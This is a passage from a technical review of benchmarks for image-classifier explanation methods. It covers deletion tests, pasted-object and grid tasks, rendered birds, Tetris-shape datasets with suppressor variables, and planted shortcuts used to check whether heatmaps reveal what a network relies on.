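Here $A(x_n)_{p_m}$ is the heatmap's total in patch $p_m$, and $x_n^{p_m}$ is the picture without that patch. Suppose four patches have drops of 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and heatmap totals of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two patches. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 2 / (4 \cdot 15) = 0.8$.

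This design answers several complaints about ROAR. It uses one network to evaluate all the attribution methods. The holes cannot reveal the class because their positions are random. The mask $M$ is independent of the class $C$, so the mutual information $I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$ is zero. The design also allows heatmaps from different networks to be compared, because it uses only the ranks of the patches. A network that is simply more confident than another has a different deletion curve for the same evidence, but doubling all its drops doesn't change the ranking of the patches.

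Hesse and colleagues deleted from each test picture the patch whose removal harmed the prediction most. Before the extra training, this lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 to 42 per cent. Afterwards, the network still reached 54 per cent with the worst patch missing, and its accuracy on intact pictures had risen slightly, to 77. This suggests that a sizeable part of the first drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with plain grey squares. However, the extra training may also have taught the network to manage without any one patch, in which case the heatmaps now describe that more robust network. Gevaert and colleagues' objection to ROAR applies here too, in a much weaker form. Hesse and colleagues checked for such changes and report that accuracy and learned features hardly differed.

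Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 attribution methods in this way, and some of their findings go against common practice. Maps that keep the sign of each pixel's score did better than maps of absolute values, the opposite of what earlier work had found. They also report in their summary that adding SmoothGrad made every method worse. SmoothGrad is appealing because it produces cleaner maps, so here a technique that makes maps look more plausible lowered their score on a measure of faithfulness.

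The value of the ranking depends on whether one accepts the reference answer, which is itself an explanation. It comes from deleting patches one by one and recording the drops in output. This is occlusion, so an occlusion map with the same patches and the same grey filler would score a perfect 1. IDSDS therefore measures agreement with occlusion on a network trained to handle deleted patches. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, setting either variable to zero brings the output down to 0, so single deletion ranks the two as equals, as the Shapley value does. The test would penalise integrated gradients, which credits only $x_1$, for using a different but defensible idea of importance. Single deletion can also miss redundant evidence, since removing one of six snow-covered patches may not change the output. Hesse and colleagues accept that they ignore combinations of patches, and argue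 that every explanation simplifies the model and that no single simplification is correct. Their test also can't judge detail within a patch, though using 64 patches instead of 16 gave similar rankings. The extra training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

### Masking a concept

Removing parts of an image can also provide a reference answer for methods that score concepts instead of ranking pixels. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare TCAV, PCBM and its own method, also called Hide and Seek. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier using concepts, then takes each concept's importance from that model's weights. Hide and Seek uses a model trained on images and captions to find the region where a concept appears, then hides that region and measures the change in the classifier's output.

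For the reference answer, Tokas and colleagues took 100 pictures that contain a concept $c$, blacked out the region that shows it, and averaged the change in the probability of a class $y$:

$$R(c, y) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \big[ f_y(x_i) - f_y(\tilde{x}_i) \big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the masked picture. They then ranked the concept-class pairs by $R$ and by each method's score, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, people annotated the regions for 26 concepts, such as eyeglasses. With two classes, "male" and "attractive", that makes 52 pairs. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, software drew the regions, and there were 2,060 pairs.

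| Correlation with the reference, ResNet-18 | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| PCBM (range of three versions) | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The winning method and the reference answer are computed in nearly the same way, since both hide a region and subtract. Tokas and colleagues admit that this could inflate the result, and added a check that does not depend on masking concepts. They planted a coloured block in the training pictures, one colour per class, at eleven rates from none of the pictures to all of them. The more a classifier could rely on the block, the less it should need real concepts. Hide and Seek's average score fell along with the classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two collections), while neither TCAV nor any version of PCBM tracked accuracy on both collections. This makes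 it more credible that Hide and Seek tracks how much a classifier uses concepts overall, but it does not test whether the method puts the right concept first, which the correlations in the table concern.

The reference answer has weaknesses too. The classifiers were trained on ordinary pictures, so the objection about unfamiliar holes applies in full. Black is also a poor neutral colour for faces, since it makes blond hair look like black hair and leaves black hair almost unchanged. Tokas and colleagues recognised this when they built their own method, which chooses among seven ways of filling a region, but the reference answer always uses black. The software that drew the regions in COCO-Stuff is also imperfect. In a calibration test, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.67 with boxes drawn by people. This may be one reason why all but one of the methods agree less well with the reference on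 COCO-Stuff. Finally, the task leaves out concepts such as lighting, which have no region to hide.

Annotations borrowed from a standard collection can be wrong. When some concepts gave odd results, Tokas and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the labels were incorrect. They dropped 27 of 170 concepts, including "clock", "mouth" and "eye".

### When photographs are the right choice

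Photographs are the natural choice when the claim is about a particular classifier in normal use. If the park wants to know which heatmaps to use with its own wolf counter, pictures from its own cameras have the right mix of weather, distances and half-hidden animals, which no artificial task can guarantee, and the classifier tested is the one the staff will use. Photographs also suit comparisons on a small budget, since the pictures, the networks and often the annotations are freely available.

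The right score depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a heatmap points to something a person wants to find, the right reference is annotated regions, ideally with a second set of annotators to show how far people agree. If the claim is about faithfulness, the score should come from removing parts of the image. IDSDS is the best founded of these removal tests when one can train the network further. When one can only send images to the classifier and read the output, the fallback is to delete a small share of the pixels, using more than one filler colour. ROAR measures a property of the dataset, so it is a good choice only for someone interested in that property.

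Annotated regions and pixel removal can also be used together. If a heatmap misses the animal, but removing its top pixels immediately lowers the "Wolf" score, that strongly suggests the classifier relies on the background. This may be enough evidence for an engineer to stop a release, but it doesn't rank the explanation methods. Ordinary photographs are also unsuitable for testing whether one method is better than another at revealing an unknown cue, because someone has to know the cue to check the result, and nobody knows it for a classifier trained on such photographs.

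## Tasks built so that the relevant region is known

A designer who needs to know the cue in advance can build images in which only the pixels in a chosen region carry information about the label, then train a classifier on them. If the classifier learns the task, it should rely on that region, and the designer knows the region's exact outline. But the images only determine what a classifier could learn, so the designer still has to test whether the classifier learned it.

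### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, build test images from real photographs. Their benchmark, BAM, pastes objects such as dogs and backpacks from one collection at random places onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. Each of the 100 pairings of ten object types with ten scene types has 1,000 images, so the scene doesn't help predict the object.

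Every picture shows an object, such as a dog, pasted onto a scene, and has a label for each. Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, so the pasted object is relevant only to the first network. They confirmed this by removing the objects, which reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's. Replacing the scenes with grey reduced the scene network's accuracy to chance and did not lower the object network's.

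These checks don't reveal how much a dog matters to either network, only that it matters more to the object network. Yang and Kim therefore score differences between heatmaps. Their model contrast score compares the two networks. If $G(f)$ is the average heatmap value inside the object's outline for network $f$, taken over correctly classified pictures, the score is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

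and a good method should make it large.

The input dependence rate needs only the scene network. It is the share of pictures in which the heatmap's value is lower on the pasted dog than on the same patch of scenery without the dog. Random choice gives 50 per cent. It is reasonable to expect a lower value on the dog, because removing the object raised the scene network's confidence in 86.7 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

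The input independence rate works with any network. An optimiser starts from the pixels of a dog and adjusts them slightly until adding them to the picture $x$ hardly changes the network's outputs:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 - \eta \lVert \delta \rVert_2 + R$$

The middle term stops the patch $\delta$ from vanishing, and $R$ keeps it looking natural. In one example the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. The rate is the share of pictures in which the heatmap changes by less than 10 per cent in that patch when the dog appears.

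The methods rank differently on the three measures. Plain gradients did very well on both input measures but had a low contrast score. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, had a higher one. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. TCAV had the highest contrast score, but it scores concepts for a whole class, so the two input measures, which compare single pictures, do not apply to it. Guided backpropagation traced the edges of the dog for both networks. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which of these properties the user needs.

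They also made a graded version, in which the dog appears in every picture of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. As the dog spreads from bamboo forests alone to all ten classes, it goes from being a strong clue to bamboo forest to being no clue at all. The accuracy lost on bamboo forests when the dog was missing generally shrank as the dog became more common. The results from TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this decline closely, while those from the other methods changed much less.

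Input independence is a less convincing measure than the contrast score, which the removal checks support directly. An evenly grey map that ignores the network would score 100 per cent on input independence because it never changes, although its contrast score would be zero. The dog that leaves the output unchanged may also contain some pixels that raise a class score and others that lower it by the same amount. Integrated gradients would then correctly report both effects, and its scores over the whole picture would still sum to the same total. But Yang and Kim keep only the positive values, so the patch would appear important. This may partly explain their finding, which they call alarming, that every heatmap method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the patch much more importance in over 80 per cent of pictures.

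### Grids and mosaics

BAM requires newly trained networks, whereas a grid of photographs works with an existing one. In the grid pointing game, the designer tiles $n$ photographs of different classes into one large picture and asks for the heatmap of one class. With $A_p$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ and $T$ for the cell that shows the class, the score is the share of positive evidence that falls in the right cell:

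$$\frac{\sum_{p \in T} \max(A_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(A_p, 0)}$$

A map that spreads attribution evenly over a grid of $n$ images scores $1/n$, or 0.25 for a grid of four. Arias-Duart and colleagues compute the same share, which they call Focus, on mosaics of four images. Two of the four images show the target class, so an even map scores 0.5, which would be twice the chance level in a grid of four different classes. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on their work.

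It remains uncertain whether the classifier finds evidence for a class only in the cell that shows it. Fresz and colleagues made one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars, and another from two breeds that look alike to a layperson, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. As they expected, scores were much lower for the dogs. The breeds share many features, so a patch of coat in the Swiss dog's cell may well raise the network's score for "Bernese". A faithful heatmap marks that patch and gets a lower score for doing so. A low score is therefore as ambiguous here as it is with human outlines, and Fresz and colleagues advise readers to consider the network's accuracy as well. That helps only partly, because a network that tells the two breeds apart in single photographs may still use evidence from both dogs when they appear side by side.

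Rao and colleagues (2022) removed the doubt by changing the network. As Fresz and colleagues describe it, each class appears at most once in the grid, and each cell has its own classification head, so no visual information passes between cells. Anything a heatmap marks outside the cell being classified is therefore wrong, even if the animals look alike. This change also makes the test narrower. It checks whether a method assigns zero to pixels that cannot affect the output, which is close to an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, and it does so on a network that nobody would otherwise use.

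Grid tasks don't test which part of the correct cell a map highlights. A map that highlights only the sofa under the cat gets a full score, and so does a map with a single bright pixel in the correct cell, as Fresz and colleagues point out.

Fresz and colleagues also score negative evidence. Their "specificity" is the share of the heatmap on the wrong cells that counts against the target class. B-cos networks, which produce their own heatmaps, do very well on the share of positive evidence but score close to zero on specificity, because their maps contain hardly any negative values. It isn't clear that this is a fault. Specificity is based on the assumption that a sports car counts against "tabby", but the network may just detect no cat features in the car, which would leave little negative evidence for any method to report.

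### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics let the designer control every object in an image and ask several questions about the same image. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses networks that answer written questions about an image. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, explain that each question depends on only one object, and that an explanation counts as correct if it highlights that object alone. Arras and colleagues compared 11 methods on this benchmark. A method that always highlights the most striking object will fail, because the correct object changes with the question. The correct region is still open to doubt, because to answer "What colour is the sphere?" a network has to identify the sphere, and it may use the other objects to do so. The networks also differ from ordinary classifiers,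 so a designer interested in those has to assume that the ranking of methods carries over.

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses an ordinary classification task. The same researchers devised the single-deletion test for photographs, but here they avoid grey holes by removing whole parts of an animal. Their renderer draws cartoon-like birds with a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. These allow 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as species. The light, the viewpoint and the background objects vary at random. A human expert correctly identified 97.4 per cent of the 500 test birds, so the task is solvable.

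To find out what the beak contributes, the designer renders the same bird in the same scene without a beak. Deleting part of a photograph can produce a picture unlike any the network was trained on, but this dataset avoids that problem because its 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so its training label divides the probability equally among all species that have the remaining parts.

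Parts also make it possible to compare different kinds of explanation. Hesse and colleagues define two "interface functions" that translate an explanation into statements about parts. One gives each part a number, which for a heatmap is the sum of the values inside that part. The other lists the parts that are important according to the explanation, for example those with at least a fixed percentage of the heatmap's total. Anyone who can write these two functions for a new kind of explanation can include it in the comparison. But there may be several reasonable ways to write them, so Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons between kinds of explanation are not entirely fair.

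Six tests then use the parts.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | How fully the explanation covers a set of parts that is enough to identify the species |
| Preservation check | How often the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
| Deletion check | How often the prediction changes when the marked parts are missing |
| Distractibility | How many of the parts and background objects that have no real effect the explanation leaves unmarked |
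| Single deletion | How well the explanation ranks the parts by the effect of removing them |
| Target sensitivity | Whether explanations for two other species mark the parts that the bird shares with each |

Suppose the network's score for the correct species is 10. It drops by 3.0 without the beak, 2.0 without the wings, 1.0 without the tail, 0.4 without the feet and 0.2 without the eyes. A heatmap puts 30 per cent of its total on the beak, 40 on the wings, 20 on the tail, 6 on the feet and 4 on the eyes. Only the beak and the wings are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. The single-deletion score rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

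$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2} = 0.95$$

A random ranking averages 0.5. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the heatmap marks the beak, wings and tail. Hesse and colleagues treat a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5 per cent. Here the feet and eyes are unimportant, and the heatmap correctly leaves both out.

An explanation that marked everything would pass the preservation and deletion checks and cover every sufficient set, but it would score 0 for distractibility. Hesse and colleagues average the first three tests in the table, then average the result with distractibility to get "completeness", so marking everything scores only 0.5. Single deletion alone gives "correctness", target sensitivity gives "contrastivity", and the overall score is the average of all three. They separately report the network's accuracy and the share of background objects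 that can be removed without much effect, because an explanation that marks the entire picture would look good if the network responded to the entire picture.

BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score across 24 pairings of a network with a method. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Taking absolute values made its maps slightly worse overall, and the same researchers later found a similar result on photographs. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because the parts are small and the two methods produce coarse maps. The order of the methods changed from one network to another. Every method was weak at correctness, because the methods mostly found the areas that mattered but did not reliably rank them.

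The parts also make it possible to examine explanations that can't be scored with an outline. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the picture with a training-picture patch that it treats as similar. Hesse and colleagues looked at 1,000 such pairs and found that only 510 showed the same part of the bird, such as the beak, in both patches. Over a quarter of the patches from the test pictures touched no part.

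The reference answer still simplifies the network, because removing parts one at a time misses their joint effects, as it does with patches. Several combinations of parts may also be enough to identify a species, and the labels do not determine which one a network uses. The synthetic data check therefore compares the explanation with the sufficient combination it matches best, which is lenient because the network may use a different one. Hesse and colleagues also tried textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but kept the simple version because the scores hardly changed.

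### Drawn shapes and patterns

With simple drawings, a designer can specify which parts of an object should matter, rather than only the object as a whole. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) draw nine classes of imaginary cells and a tenth class of empty pictures, on three kinds of background. Some cells are round, with or without a bar or a plus sign inside, some are rectangular with differently coloured borders, and some have one, three or eight tails. The reference map assigns 0 to pixels that should not matter, 0.4 to pixels that only show where the cell is, and 0.9 to pixels that distinguish its class. This separates a heatmap that covers the whole cell from one that picks out the bar.

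The more finely a task specifies the relevant region, the more the designer has to decide. For example, a plain round cell differs from a barred one in having no bar, which no pixel can show directly. The program marks the plain cell's border as its distinguishing feature, although the barred cell has a border too. Tjoa and Guan concede that there may be no single unambiguous way to define the maps, and they let users edit them.

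Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to state how much each shape matters. Their pictures contain circles, squares and crosses, at most two of each, and a formula turns the counts $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into a number for the network to predict:

$$F = 0.55\, g_1 + 0.27\, g_2 + 0.18\, g_3$$

The weights serve as the correct importance of each kind of shape, on the assumption that a network that predicts $F$ accurately must in effect have learned them. This assumption is plausible when the output is a number, but it works less well for classification, where the label is 1 if $g_1 - 0.5\, g_2 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. With at most two shapes of each kind, one circle is enough to balance two squares, so the label is 0 exactly when the picture has at least one square and no circle. A network could learn that rule and classify every picture correctly without representing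 the weights 1 and 0.5 that the reference map assigns. Labels carry much less information than numbers, and many different weights would produce the same labels.

Several recent methods are meant to produce sharper heatmaps, but large shapes cannot test whether they do. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place circles, squares and triangles, filled or hollow, on crowded cartoon scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, angle, size and position, and some are very small, which is hard for methods that produce coarse, blob-like maps. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same collection, and the test pictures use backgrounds that were not used in training. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

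Domeniconi and colleagues use these pictures mainly to compare scores rather than methods. They computed several common scores for the heatmaps of ten methods and checked which agreed best with the known outlines. Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It keeps only the highlighted part of a picture and measures how much confidence the network loses. Their own score, ARCC, agreed best, but it includes a reward for maps that highlight little, and the correct region in these pictures is often tiny. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did no better than ROAD, the ROAR variant that is one of ARCC's components.

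A network must use the area inside the outline to tell a hollow circle from a filled one, even though a hollow circle shows only background there. If the reference map contains only the outline, a heatmap that correctly marks the inside loses points.

Backgrounds are the main subject of Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*. They draw tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on small grey pictures, and networks have to sort the pictures into two classes. In the simplest version, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. A second version multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it, and a third moves and rotates the shapes at random. In the fourth, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both bright or both dark) or opposite signs. Each version comes with three backgrounds: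 independent random noise for every pixel, the same noise after smoothing, and photographs from ImageNet. In the additive versions a picture $x$ mixes a shape $a$ with a background $b$:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, b$$

Clark and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ so that the networks reached at least 80 per cent accuracy on average.

When the shapes have fixed positions, the reference pixels cover both positions in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. One score, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the heatmap's total importance that falls on the reference pixels. It suits cases where a network relies on only part of a shape, because a heatmap that marks just that part still scores 1. Another score measures the least work needed to move the heatmap's importance onto the reference pixels, so importance just outside them is penalized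 less than importance far away.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three types of model and added four null methods, which ignore the model: two edge detectors, a random map and the image itself. No method was best in every test. One edge detector beat nearly all the real methods on moving shapes and on paired shapes when the background was smooth. They advise caution about the moving-shapes result because the networks could learn that task only when the shapes stood out strongly, and edge detectors naturally do well on such shapes. Heatmap quality also varied widely between models with similar accuracy. Most methods scored lower on smooth noise than on independent noise, and Clark and colleagues' explanation for this calls the reference answer into question.

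### When the model uses a pixel that says nothing about the label

Their explanation is that smooth backgrounds contain suppressor variables. A suppressor is unrelated to the label on its own, but it helps a model cancel out noise elsewhere. In a photograph, part of the background may show how bright the light was, and a network can use that information to correct the brightness of the object.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Let the signal $s$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and let $n$ be random noise, independent of the class. The model sees

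$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ and is always right. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, a model that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right about 69 per cent of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ a score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of $-x_2$. This gives the following results for two examples of the positive class.

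| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Output if $x_2$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 3$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| $n = -3$ | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

When the noise is $-3$, a heatmap of positive evidence would highlight only $x_2$, the variable that has nothing to do with the class.

Clark and colleagues would count this as an error. They require an important feature to be associated with the label, either statistically or by construction, and $x_2$ is not. They argue that users often expect a heatmap to show what is related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a highlight on healthy tissue beside a lesion may conclude that the tissue is part of the disease, when the network only used it to estimate the brightness of the scan. Removal tests would not prevent this mistake, because they also rate $x_2$ as important. Clark and colleagues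 cite Wilming and colleagues, who proved for a similar two-variable example that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance.

The opposite answer is that the model does use $x_2$. In the second row of the table, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from 1 to $-2$ and reverses the prediction. Anyone who wants to know what could change the model's answer needs to know about $x_2$, and an explanation that left it out would be unfaithful. $x_2$ is also important by the standard of FunnyBirds, which measures what happens when a part is missing. Although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label, someone who already knows that $x_1$ is 4 can determine the class by learning that $x_2$ is 3.

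A purely statistical definition of importance is hard to maintain for the version of XAI-TRIS with paired shapes. The T is bright in half of the pictures of each class and dark in the other half, so no pixel of the T is associated with the label on its own. Clark and colleagues rightly still count the T as important, but they can do so only because their definition also includes features that matter by construction. If a pixel can matter through its combination with the L, it is hard to see why $x_2$ cannot matter through its combination with $x_1$.

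The suppressor therefore belongs in the reference answer if a comparison claims to measure faithfulness, but not if the claim is about which pixels are related to a disease. The second claim is about the data, and a researcher could study it without a classifier. The results of XAI-TRIS suggest that the difference matters in practice. In the simplest version, the three types of model reached 88 to 90 per cent accuracy on independent noise with $\alpha$ at 0.03. On smooth noise they reached almost 100 per cent, even though the shapes were fainter, with $\alpha$ at 0.02. This is probably because neighbouring pixels share the same background value, so a model can subtract the background from the shape. If so, some of the methods that lost points on smooth noise were showing what the model did. The same objection applies to Domeniconi and colleagues' statement that including background in a heatmap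 is "definitely an error", because a background that is equally common in every class can still help a network find the edge of a shape.

A designer can avoid the dispute by knowing where the suppressors are and scoring them separately. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which describes a platform for running such benchmarks, includes a suitable design. The signal is two blobs on the left of a tiny picture, one above the other. A distractor unrelated to the class is two blobs along the top. The top left corner therefore contains both signal and distractor, like $x_1$, and the top right contains only the distractor, like $x_2$. Evaluators can then report how much of each heatmap falls on the signal, on the top right blob and elsewhere. Only the share that falls elsewhere is an error under both definitions. The same platform has a more realistic task, in which software adds round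 or irregular artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. Its suppressors are harder to separate because any brain tissue around a lesion may be one.

### Checking that the model learned the intended rule

All these designs need high accuracy, which is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it shows only that the network found some rule that works on the test pictures. The test pictures should therefore differ from the training pictures in everything that should not matter, as Domeniconi and colleagues did by using new backgrounds. Even then, two different rules can give identical labels, as with the circles and squares of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. An accuracy threshold of 80 per cent leaves many predictions that the intended rule does not explain, which is one reason Clark and colleagues score only correctly classified pictures.

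Removing parts of the input gives better evidence, and it is worth testing the network both without the informative region and with only that region, as Yang and Kim did. If accuracy falls to chance without the informative region, the rest of the picture is not enough for the network. The network does not need the rest if accuracy holds up when only the informative region remains. This second test also exposes suppressors. In the two-variable example, setting $x_1$ to zero reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, but setting $x_2$ to zero also reduces it, to 69 per cent, so the supposedly irrelevant variable matters. In BAM, the object network did just as well on plain grey, so the scenes passed this test. When accuracy does drop, the cause may be that the picture is unfamiliar, so it helps if the training set included incomplete pictures, as in FunnyBirds.

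Designers can also check for cues they left in by accident. They can cover the informative region in every picture with a box of the same size and train a new network on the result. If the network beats chance, something outside the region reveals the label. If the box followed the outline of the shape, it would itself reveal the class, which is the weakness that critics found in ROAR.

Averages can hide exceptions, so a designer should also check for each image that the network behaves as the reference answer assumes. For target sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues keep only the birds for which removing the shared parts affects the network's output for the two species in the expected way. A network trained a second time may rely on a different part of the same shape, so the designer should repeat the checks for every network in the comparison. Clark and colleagues trained five networks for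 each combination of task and model type.

The evidence should not come from an explanation method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues validated their reference maps with LIME, which they modified to try every combination of shapes instead of a random sample. LIME's maps agreed closely with the reference maps, both for the formula and for a trained network. The agreement supports the reference maps for the formula, but the formula's workings are already known. For the trained network, the agreement is evidence only if LIME is right, which is what a comparison is supposed to test. A task approved this way would favour LIME over any method that disagrees with it.

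## Tasks with planted shortcuts and triggers

A designer can also plant a fault in a realistic classifier and test whether an explanation reveals it. The fault may be a shortcut, like the snow behind the wolves, or a trigger, such as a small sticker that makes the network give an unrelated label to any picture containing it. The designer knows what the explanation should reveal, and the network can still be as large and accurate as one in ordinary use.

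This design suits comparisons between heatmaps and synthesised images, because both can help a person find a fault. If a network labels any picture with a fork in it "cicada", a heatmap can highlight the fork in a photograph, and an image synthesised for "cicada" can contain prongs. An evaluator can show each to a group of people and count how many name the fork. Synthesis has an advantage, though, because it needs only the network, while a heatmap can show the fork only if someone already has a photograph of one.

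### Captions and backgrounds

The 2017 paper that introduced TCAV, which scores concepts using example pictures that users supply, contains an early version of the design. The researchers wrote captions into the training pictures and varied how often a caption named the wrong class. If the captions are always right, a network can rely on them and ignore the object. Its accuracy on pictures without captions shows how much it relied on them, and the researchers can check the concept scores against this result. Tokas and colleagues' test with coloured blocks works much the same way.

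Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ask which explanation methods help with which kinds of bug. They sort bugs by whether they arise in the training data, in the network's weights, or in the pictures that users submit later. To plant a shortcut in the data, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished the two backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy when the pictures contained no animals.

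Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of 15 methods with two reference maps, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The first reference map is the background without the animal. The second weights that background by the heatmap that the same method produces when no animal is present. On the second reference, all methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, which Adebayo and colleagues take as evidence that heatmaps can expose the shortcut. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the picture, scored highest on the second reference but only 0.08 on the first, where 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The second reference is partly the method's own output, so a method scores higher on it if it treats the background the same way with and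 without an animal, as an edge detector would.

The methods did worse on other bugs. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training pictures the wrong label. They then compared heatmaps from networks that had learned the right label for a picture with heatmaps of the same picture from networks that had learned the wrong one. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps was between 0.73 and 0.99, so they gave little sign of the error. When the researchers reset the weights in the network's upper layers, guided backpropagation and several related methods still produced almost the same maps.

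They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with a network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For a sound network, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps missed the part they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected the networks with reset weights or mislabelled training data much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might depend more on heatmaps in a task less familiar to them than identifying dog breeds. Evaluators running any such study have to make sure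 that the predictions alone don't reveal the fault.

Planted shortcuts can also be used to evaluate tests that take less work to run. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses this design to check whether the methods that do best on its own faithfulness tests are also best at exposing a known shortcut.

### Making the planted cue necessary

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the reference answer in the task with birds and dogs. They trained a network on the same data and found that it reached high accuracy with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both. Either cue predicts the label perfectly, so training does not force the network to ignore the other. The 97 per cent accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough, but a heatmap that also marks the bird may be right.

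Their remedy is to change the labels as well as the pictures. With two classes, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

Next they alter part of each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. If $r$ is 0.8 and the network is right 95 per cent of the time, at least 15 percentage points of that accuracy depend on the watermark. If $r$ is 0.5, the original content carries no information about the label, so any accuracy above chance depends on the watermark. A network that ignores the watermark could exceed $r$ by luck, but with 200 test pictures and $r = 0.5$, its chance of reaching 95 per cent is below one in $10^{40}$.

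The score, which resembles importance mass accuracy in XAI-TRIS, is the share of the heatmap's total absolute value that falls in the region where the alterations can occur. As with the tetrominoes, that region has to include every place where any class could have an alteration, because a missing watermark also helps identify the class.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on two similar bird species, with $r = 0.5$ and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and for these nearly all of the heatmap should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its total attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture on average. An even map would have scored 40 per cent, so SHAP's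 score was about halfway between that and a perfect 100 per cent.

Even a faithful heatmap may not get a perfect score on some alterations. For example, a network may detect an unusually bright area by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The surroundings then act like the suppressor variables in XAI-TRIS, and a faithful heatmap will mark some of them. A watermark is a safer test because the network can detect it without such a comparison.

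### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An evaluator who plants a shortcut knows which images contain it, but an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never look at one of those images. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that studies that show people only images with the bug assume the images have been ideally selected, and so may make explanations look more useful than they are.

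Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, test this situation directly. They used X-rays of hands, labelled by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. Into one class of each they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut $c$, they added it to pictures that the network $f$ did not already assign to the linked class $j$, and counted how often the prediction switched:

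$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big( f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \big)$$

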